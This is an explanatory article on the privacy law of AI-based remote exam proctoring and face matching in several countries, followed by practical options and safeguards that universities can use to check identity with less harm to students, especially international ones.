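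But McMaster had not told students clearly enough what the software collected and why. Its contract also failed to protect the data adequately, because Respondus could use students' recordings without their consent to improve its products. The commissioner's office recommended that McMaster get Respondus to stop this. It also recommended that the university add safeguards for the use of AI, including an assessment of the software's risks and a way for students to opt out.

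A 2022 report led by Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was more critical, concluding that AI-based exam monitoring at Canadian universities did not meet legal thresholds for privacy. The McMaster findings carry more legal weight because they came from the regulator. They suggest that in Ontario the details of a contract can matter more than whether the student agreed.

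Quebec has a much stricter rule for biometric identity checks. An organisation must notify the province's privacy commission before using one, get the person's express consent and offer another way to prove identity. The commission can order an organisation to stop using a biometric system or destroy its database. Students in Montreal therefore have a right to refuse a face match, which students in Toronto do not have. The protection does not depend on citizenship in either province.

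### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so British universities also need an exception before they use software to match faces. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, applies this requirement to both verification and identification. Its 2024 guidance on biometrics says that explicit consent will often be the most suitable exception, but is valid only if people can refuse without penalty. Where an organisation has power over someone, as an employer or university does, it needs to offer a genuine alternative.

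The ICO has not published a major decision on face matching in university exams. In the closest case, in February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 sites. Serco had not offered staff an alternative, and the ICO thought that cards or fobs would have worked. A university that made face scans compulsory for recording attendance would have much the same problem. Its role as a student visa sponsor would not do much to justify the scans, since the Home Office accepts paper registers.

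British universities have an argument that the Spanish universities lacked, because UK law already lists public-interest exceptions, including one for preventing unlawful acts. That exception fits paid impersonation better than ordinary cheating, since copying an answer usually breaks a university's rules rather than the law. The university would still have to show that face matching was necessary.

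UK data protection law covers everyone whose data a British university uses, including a student who takes an exam in Kenya. She can complain to the ICO or sue for damages. If she studies in England or Wales, she can also take an unresolved complaint about how the university treated her to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which is free for students and can recommend a remedy. However, an exemption for immigration control can limit an international student's right to see data about her. The government had to rewrite this exemption after courts twice found it unlawful.

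### India

An Indian case shows that students can successfully challenge remote proctoring without relying on privacy law. In September 2020 the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru withdrew from the common law-school entrance exam and announced its own test, which applicants would take at home under remote proctoring. Applicants had little more than a week's notice. The university held the test on 12 September and repeated it two days later for those who had had technical problems.

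On 21 September the Supreme Court cancelled the university's test and ordered it to admit students through the common exam. The court found that the university had not followed its own rules and was bound by its agreement with the other law schools. It also found that the home test could not ensure transparency and integrity, and that the short notice and technical requirements had kept many people from taking part, which violated their constitutional right to equality. An applicant without a suitable computer or a steady connection could therefore win on grounds of access, even if she did not object to being filmed.

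India passed a general data protection law in 2023, but rules issued in November 2025 delayed most of its duties until May 2027. Organisations will then usually need free, specific and informed consent, although the law allows some uses without it. The law has no special category for biometric data. Students will have to complain to the university or company first and can then go to a new Data Protection Board, which can impose large fines but cannot award compensation to students.

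Until May 2027, rules from 2011 require companies to get written consent for biometric data. They apply to commercial organisations, so they may cover a proctoring company but not a public university.

The new law will apply to foreign universities that offer courses to people in India. It will protect students outside India much less when their recordings are sent there. For example, if an American proctoring company hires an Indian firm to watch exams taken in Canada, the Indian firm will have to keep the recordings secure but will be exempt from most of the law's other duties.

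### Australia and New Zealand

In Australia, federal privacy law treats biometric templates as sensitive information, which an organisation may usually collect only with consent. This law covers private universities and the Australian National University, but most public universities are subject to state law instead, so students' rights over the same face check can depend on where they study. The University of Melbourne, for example, must follow Victorian law, whose definition of sensitive information does not mention biometrics.

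Australian state law can limit monitoring. In 2025 Victoria's information commissioner found that the University of Melbourne had broken privacy law by using Wi-Fi location data to identify students at a sit-in. The university had not told students clearly enough that it might use the data this way. The same reasoning could apply if a university used location data from an attendance app to discipline students.

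Since June 2025, people in Australia, including non-Australians, can also sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if these were intentional or reckless. Public authorities acting in good faith are exempt, which could make it difficult to sue a public university.

New Zealand introduced a code for biometrics in November 2025 and gave organisations that already used them until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must show that its biometric system is effective, that nothing less intrusive would work as well, and that the benefits are proportionate to the risks. It must also tell people about any alternative, but it does not generally need their consent. The code also restricts software that infers emotions.

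New Zealand's privacy law applies to its universities wherever the student is. The university must justify the check for everyone, including students who would have clicked "I agree", which avoids the question of whether a student who needs her degree can freely consent. How well this protects students depends largely on how strictly the Privacy Commissioner interprets the requirement that the check be "effective". Students can complain to the commissioner and then take a case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages.

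### China

Chinese law on biometric data looks stricter on paper than practice in Nanjing's lecture halls might suggest. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data as sensitive, and an organisation may process it only for a specific purpose and where sufficiently necessary. If the organisation relies on consent, the person must agree to this use separately. Under rules in force since June 2025, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses.

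A university that admits students to their dormitory only by face scan would therefore have trouble complying, because it could use a card reader instead. Software that counts raised heads without recognising anyone probably falls outside the face recognition rules, but filming students still uses their personal information.

In China, the internet regulator and the police enforce the rules, and people can also sue. The organisation must then prove that it was not at fault, which helps a student who can't examine the software. But she has to be willing to take her own university to court, and many international students depend on the university for their visa and often their housing.

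The law protects foreigners in China, and its text also covers organisations abroad that analyse the behaviour of people in China. It could therefore apply to an American university that monitors a student's exam in Shanghai. In practice, a Chinese regulator would have little power over a university with no staff or property in China.

### Brazil

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR but is more favourable to identity checks. It classes biometric data as sensitive, so an organisation normally needs a person's specific consent to use them. Consent is not required when the data are used to prevent fraud and protect the person's security while an electronic system identifies or authenticates that person. A university could argue that this exception covers a face check at the start of an exam. The exception does not apply if the student's fundamental rights outweigh the university's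 reasons, and it would be a weaker justification for recording the student's room for three hours.

The law applies when an organisation collects data in Brazil or offers services to people there, so the student in São Paulo who takes an American university's exam has rights under it. She can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. She can also ask for a review of a decision made solely by software, although the law does not guarantee a human reviewer.

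### One exam, three countries

Suppose a student in Pune, India, takes an online degree at a public university in Ontario. The university uses a proctoring company based in the United States, whose software fails to recognise her and ends her exam. The company tells her that it may keep the recording to improve its product. She wants to resit the exam, see the recording and have it deleted.

Only the university can give the student a resit. Her deadline to appeal might pass while the university waits for the company to explain what happened.

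She can request the recording from the university under Ontario law, which gives this right to anyone, wherever they live. If the company has the only copy, it may tell her to ask the university, because it was working on the university's behalf. The university may reply that it can't retrieve the file.

It is even less clear who could make the company delete the recording. FERPA does not apply to a Canadian university. The Illinois law would be of little use even if the company were based in Chicago, because the student was in Pune. The US Federal Trade Commission accepts complaints from abroad about unfair business practices, but it doesn't resolve individual disputes. Canada's federal privacy commissioner may be able to investigate an American company with a substantial connection to Canada, but could decide that the matter belongs to Ontario. In India, the new law's main duties do not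 apply yet. After May 2027, the Data Protection Board could consider her complaint, but it would struggle to enforce a decision against organisations in North America.

Her best first step is to complain to the university in writing about all three problems, because it chose the company and signed the contract. If that fails, she can complain to the Ontario commissioner, whose office held McMaster responsible for what its contract allowed Respondus to do. But the McMaster investigation ran from 2021 to 2024, long enough for a student on a three-year degree to graduate or drop out.

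## How can a university check identity with less harm?

A supervised exam hall is usually the least harmful option for students who live near campus, because an invigilator can compare a face with a student card without collecting biometric data. It can be the most harmful option for students abroad, who might need a flight and a visa to get there. A university that teaches both groups will probably need more than one method.

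| Option | What it can prevent | Who bears the burden | Main cost to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video check by the university's own staff | A stand-in at the start of the exam | Staff, and students in distant time zones | A few minutes of staff time per student |
| Supervised hall | Stand-ins and most visible cheating, if invigilators watch closely | Students who live far away, are ill or care for others | Rooms and invigilators |
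| Partner test centre abroad | The same as a hall, if the centre's staff are honest | Students far from a city or in a country without a centre | Centre fees and inspections |
| Oral exam | Stand-ins, and answers the student doesn't understand | Anxious students and those speaking a second language | Examiners' time |
| Open-book assessment | Only the illicit use of notes, because students may use them | Lecturers, who have to write new questions | Redesign and marking |
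| Live human proctoring | Stand-ins and some cheating | Students who don't want strangers to see their homes | Higher fees than for automated proctoring |
| Face matching with a real opt-out | Stand-ins | Students whom the software fails to recognise | A licence, plus staff for the alternative |

### What students at the University of Queensland asked for

In 2020 the University of Queensland in Australia used ProctorU for remote exams. Students asked the university to verify their identities itself instead of letting the company read their ID and analyse their faces, according to Dawn's *'Unfair surveillance'?* (2020). By November the university had not agreed. It could have checked identities itself and still supervised the exams by webcam.

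In such a system, a staff member would meet each student in a short video call before the exam and compare her face with the photograph on her student record. The company would not receive a copy of her passport or measurements of her face. Staff could also sort out a family name and given name in reversed order, or an unfamiliar identity card, more easily than an outside proctor, because they can see the rest of her record. An international student stuck abroad could have joined a video call, but she could not have reached an exam hall in Brisbane because Australia's borders were closed to most foreigners at the time.

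The main expense of having staff check identity is their time. At three minutes per check, 300 students would require 15 hours of staff time, or ten people working for an hour and a half just before the exam. Oregon State Ecampus' *exploring technology as an online exam proctoring solution* reports that the university's online division handled about 50,000 exams for students around the world in 2022–23. A three-minute check before each exam would have taken about 2,500 hours, roughly one and a half full-time jobs. A large university could afford that, but most of the work would fall in a few exam weeks. Staff could spread the calls over the days before the exam, but then someone else could take the exam in the student's place.

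Human checks also miss some impostors, as the face comparison experiment above showed. People recognise familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones, so a tutor who has taught the student all term is a better judge than an administrator who has never met her.

Some lecturers supervise the whole exam themselves. Jennifer Buckley, an engineering professor at the University of Delaware, decided against ProctorU after students told her that its proctors had interrupted exams and asked students to show they weren't cheating. She and her assistants watched on Zoom instead, Dawn reported.

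### Exam halls and test centres abroad

In an exam hall, students don't need a camera to detect their faces, and they can ask for a break, but they have to be there at a fixed time. In *Every Exam They Take, We'll Be Watching Them*, Johri describes holding in-person finals for his online courses and checking IDs himself, but he found that the timing didn't work for many of his students. Even a local trip can be a burden. One person surveyed by Hutchinson and colleagues could reach the nearest exam centre only by an hour-long bus ride or a $30 taxi.

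Students abroad can take exams at a partner test centre instead of travelling to campus, which may work well if there is a centre in their city. But a student whose country has no centre may need a visa to take the exam in a neighbouring country, and the visa might not arrive in time. A refugee without a passport may be unable to go at all. Replacing remote exams with test centres would make things worse for these students, so the university should keep a remote option for them.

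In 2021 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, recommended that nobody should miss a remotely proctored exam because they can't pay the service's fee, according to Biometric Update's *Education and science group*. The ACM compared this to universities waiving laboratory fees for poorer students. The same argument applies to test centre fees, and a university that requires students to travel to a centre could also pay their fares.

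Test centres can also collect biometrics. Pearson's centres used the palm scans that led to the Illinois settlement described above, so a university that wants to avoid biometrics has to rule them out in its contract. It should also send its own staff to some sessions unannounced, because corrupt centre staff made the TOEIC fraud possible.

### Oral exams and open-book work

An examiner who talks to a student can check her identity and whether she understands her own answers. But talking to 200 students for ten minutes each takes more than 33 hours. Examiners could instead pick a tenth of the class at random for each assignment. A student who hires somebody to write three assignments would then have a 27 per cent chance of being picked at least once. Random selection is also fairer than choosing students who seem suspicious, because an examiner might mistake a foreign student's unusual phrasing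 for a sign of cheating.

Oral exams have their own disadvantages for international students. Someone who writes well in English may struggle to explain the same argument aloud, and the examiner can't mark her anonymously. In a remote oral exam, a stand-in could use a deepfake to pass as the student. Recording the exam would help a student who wants to appeal, but it would give the university another video to protect.

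Open-book assessment is the easiest option for students abroad, because they can work at home at a reasonable hour without a webcam. However, it provides the weakest evidence of who did the work. Letting students use their notes does not stop them from hiring someone to write their answers, and AI can now answer many exam questions well.

Still, *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* reports that many of the lecturers surveyed had devised assessments that didn't need proctoring. During the pandemic, the University of Michigan–Dearborn refused to adopt any new proctoring software and instead spent the money on staff who helped lecturers redesign their assessments.

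*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) recommends that universities pair realistic, open tasks with a small number of supervised or oral checkpoints, though they would then have to manage two kinds of assessment. A student abroad could travel to a test centre once a year instead of sitting eight monitored exams in her bedroom. But each checkpoint would count for more, so a failed identity check there would do more damage.

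### Live proctors and opt-outs

A live proctor can let a student in when the software fails to recognise her, which automated proctoring alone can't do. Meazure Learning's *Is Your Institution’s Security an Illusion?* acknowledges that live proctoring costs more than the alternatives, a credible admission because the company sells live proctoring. If one proctor watches 12 students, a three-hour exam for 300 students takes 75 hours of proctors' time, five times as much as the identity checks in the example above. Proctors may also judge some nationalities more harshly than others, as the Duolingo experiments suggest.

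A university can switch off the features it doesn't need, whichever service it uses. George Washington University's *New Study Examines Privacy and Security Perceptions of Online Education Proctoring Services* (2021) reports that the researchers recommend "the minimum number of monitoring types necessary". For an open-book exam, for example, a university could check identity and skip gaze tracking. Hutchinson and colleagues mention that software could also blur parts of the picture that aren't needed to detect cheating.

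An opt-out from face matching protects students only if they know about it and lose nothing by using it. In autumn 2020, Santa Monica College in California had to exempt anyone who objected to video proctoring, but many students had never heard of the exemption, according to a student newspaper article reposted on *proctorio in the news*. After 1,200 students signed a petition against Respondus, the University of Massachusetts Lowell went further and announced that lecturers could not require the software.

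The alternative also has to be a proper identity check, because a student who plans to send a stand-in will choose whichever check is easier to fool. A video call with staff would be a proper check. Spanish regulators also require the alternative to be a real option, and for students abroad a video call would be one, while an exam hall in Spain often isn't. If a tenth of a class of 300 opts out, staff have to make only 30 calls.

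### How universities choose proctoring software

Many of these problems begin when a university buys the software. Elisa Shioji and colleagues studied how institutions make this decision in *It's been Lovely Watching you*, presented at an IEEE security conference in 2025. According to a summary by Hutchinson and colleagues, universities often lack the technical expertise or oversight to assess proctoring software, so they can end up with weak encryption, poor control over who can see the data, and little information about how long the company keeps it. Universities rarely consider sharing the decision among more people because this is hard to do in an institution. The summary is probably reliable, since the researcher Adam Aviv worked on both papers.

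Students may assume that their university has checked the proctoring software more thoroughly than it has. In the survey by Balash and colleagues, students said their university would not use the software if it were dangerous. The researchers recommend involving students in every step, starting with the decision whether to use proctoring at all.

In interviews with 14 administrators and distance-learning coordinators, colleges reported weighing four factors: cost and ease of use, lecturers' worries about cheating, how much people used the software, and students' experiences. The error rate was not among them. Colleges that put lecturers' worries first kept the software, while those that put students' experiences first stopped paying for it.

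Deciding whether to use proctoring software can be difficult. At the University of Colorado Boulder, one group recommended against Proctorio because of privacy concerns. A faculty subcommittee that began studying its use and cost in autumn 2021 found "not enough evidence to make a strong recommendation", according to the university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*. The university eventually dropped campus-wide proctoring because of low use, licence costs and the effects on students, but its business school kept Proctorio.

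Outsiders often can't see how a university chose its proctoring software. *Vendors & agreements*, a website about the University of Minnesota's technology contracts, notes that the university has not disclosed who scored the 2024 bids for proctoring software. British Columbia offers a more open model. The British Columbia Institute of Technology requires an assessment of the algorithm's impact before it approves a proctoring system, according to BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*. The article's author, a critic of proctoring, also founded an online library of more than 500 privacy assessments from public institutions in the province. Universities elsewhere could read these before starting their own.

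A buyer should ask what the software can do without a person's approval. Only ten of the 24 products that Heinrich could analyse clearly ruled out both automated decisions and automated alerts, which tell a student to fix a technical problem. Her university, Massey in New Zealand, suspended online proctoring for a year to reconsider it.

### Safeguards for universities that keep the software

There seems to be no published trial of any of the following safeguards in university exams. The last column gives the closest evidence.

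| Safeguard | Failure it would have addressed | Closest evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty from a flag alone | A proctor ended a disabled student's exam because she had reached the maximum number of flags | Duolingo's proctors rejected more fake alerts after clearer instructions |
| Tests by skin tone and disability before use | VU Amsterdam relied on Proctorio's assurances about bias | The Louisville study found a large gap in flags with only 357 students |
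| Published error rates | Robin Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software | None |
| Short retention | Hackers took ProctorU records that were more than five years old | None, but nobody can steal a deleted file |
| A fallback during the exam | Areeb Khan could not log in to a practice bar exam | None; ExamSoft now checks identity after the exam by default |
| Extra time after a failed login | Proctorio shut Pocornie out during exams | None |
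| Fast complaint handling | VU Amsterdam took seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint | None |
| A pause before a report to immigration authorities | Many people accused in the TOEIC case had to leave before they could contest the finding | None, though Australia requires a similar pause |

Most of these measures are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent, so a university can adopt them without waiting for a trial. But it should measure whether they work.

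### Testing the software and publishing the results

Before using the software in real exams, a university could pay volunteers to take a mock exam on their own computers in their usual rooms, some after dark and some abroad. Volunteers could match their own skin tone to a chart, so staff would not have to classify it from photographs.

A small test can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If the software recognises all of 100 darker-skinned volunteers, it could still plausibly fail for up to about 3 per cent of darker-skinned students. Average failure rates are even less useful for disability, because a screen magnifier and a tic cause different problems. If the software blocks even one student's magnifier, the university has a problem to fix. The test should also cover the paperwork for accommodations, since Kwapisz and colleagues mention a student whose exam was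 delayed because the proctoring service didn't know about theirs.

After each exam period, the university could publish how many students failed a check, how many were flagged, how many flags staff reviewed and how many they upheld. It should break these figures down by group, including nationality, and withhold any so small that they would identify someone. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) tested whether the gender, age or nationality of proctors or test-takers affected proctors' decisions, and a university could run the same analysis on its own reviewers.

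The supplier's contract must allow publication. Biometric Update reports that the ACM wants suppliers to promise not to suppress warnings about defects or use legal threats to hide legitimate criticism of their products. A university could make both promises a condition of buying the software.

### When a check fails during the exam

Khan described days of exchanges with customer service over his failed login, but ExamSoft told Dawn that it had solved the problem "within minutes". Both accounts could be true if he spent days trying to reach someone who could help. In a real exam, the student needs help within minutes of the first failure, so the university should measure the delay from that failure.

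*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends having a technical support team available during remote exams. An article by SPARC (2021), an organisation that promotes open education, argues that a chatbot is not adequate support in an important exam. Support staff also need the authority to let a student in. After two failed face checks, for example, they could check her face against her student record on a video call, or let her start and verify her identity afterwards. Students abroad must be able to reach them at the time of their exam, through a phone number or website that works in their country.

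When the software or a lost connection interrupts an exam, the university should automatically give back the lost minutes, plus a few more for the student to settle down again. It should add these minutes to any extra time a disabled student already has. One respondent told Hutchinson and colleagues that the software had paused an exam because it couldn't detect the respondent for "a split second", and another lost the connection and had no way to rejoin.

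A dishonest student could fake a failed login to get the questions from a friend who started on time. This is a reason to limit how late anyone can start the same paper and to have a second paper ready for students who miss the limit, but not to refuse everyone extra time.

### Flags, complaints and visa reports

Reviewers can easily evade a rule against penalties based on flags alone, as Duolingo's first experiment showed. The university should therefore require them to write down what they saw or heard, apart from the flag, that suggests cheating. It could also occasionally attach a fake alert to an ordinary recording, as Duolingo did, without consequences for the student. If reviewers uphold half of the fake alerts, the university needs to retrain them before they judge anyone else.

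A university could delete most recordings soon after the appeal deadline. It could keep disputed recordings until any appeal and immigration case has ended, and give the accused student a copy. Students also need a way to check that deletion happens. Heinrich found that Proctortrack has a dashboard showing what data it has collected and their scheduled deletion date.

Complaints about access need a faster process than ordinary grievances, because the student may have another exam with the same software the following week. The university could immediately offer her a different way to take that exam, before deciding who was right about the last one. A full investigation can then take longer without doing more harm.

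For a student on a visa, any pause for an appeal has to come before the university's decision to withdraw her becomes final. A UK university can't simply hold back a report that is already due, but its rules could say that a withdrawal based on a failed identity check or a flag takes effect only after she has had a chance to appeal. She should keep attending classes in the meantime, since the university also has to report students who stop taking part. Some students who did cheat would stay enrolled a few weeks longer, but that is much less harmful than making an innocent student leave the country.

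### A proposed open standard for flags

Even if universities published their figures, they would be hard to compare because each product defines its flags differently. One might report a missing face after five seconds and another after thirty. Heinrich proposes an open standard for recording flags, meaning a public specification that any supplier could follow. Students could then see all the flags about them in one place, whichever product raised them, and discuss them with staff. Universities could also pool anonymised flags so that researchers could study how accurate proctoring is, which she says they cannot currently do.

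To be useful, each record would need to include at least the type and length of the event, the software's version and settings, and the reviewer's decision. Pooled records could provide the large samples that a bias audit needs, if enough students agreed to include their skin tone or disability. But the records would show how often reviewers upheld flags, not how often students cheated, so researchers would still need experiments like the one at Twente.

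Heinrich also proposes a standard for identity profiles. A student would own a profile of her face, voice, typing or other traits, and decide which parts each university could use. An international student could take the same profile from one country to the next. But a poor reference image could also stay in her profile when she changes universities, and a stolen profile would reveal more about her than an exam photo.

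Such systems have been hard to sustain. TRUSTID, a research prototype, stored students' face and voice profiles in a phone app and let students give their university access, but its public code had not changed since July 2023. Heinrich could find no current version of TeSLA, an identity system that had European Commission funding. She acknowledges that open standards are difficult to define and get adopted, and suppliers have little reason to make their error rates easy to compare. Universities could give suppliers a reason by requiring a common format for flags in their tenders. This would be a better first step than shared identity profiles because it requires no new biometric data.
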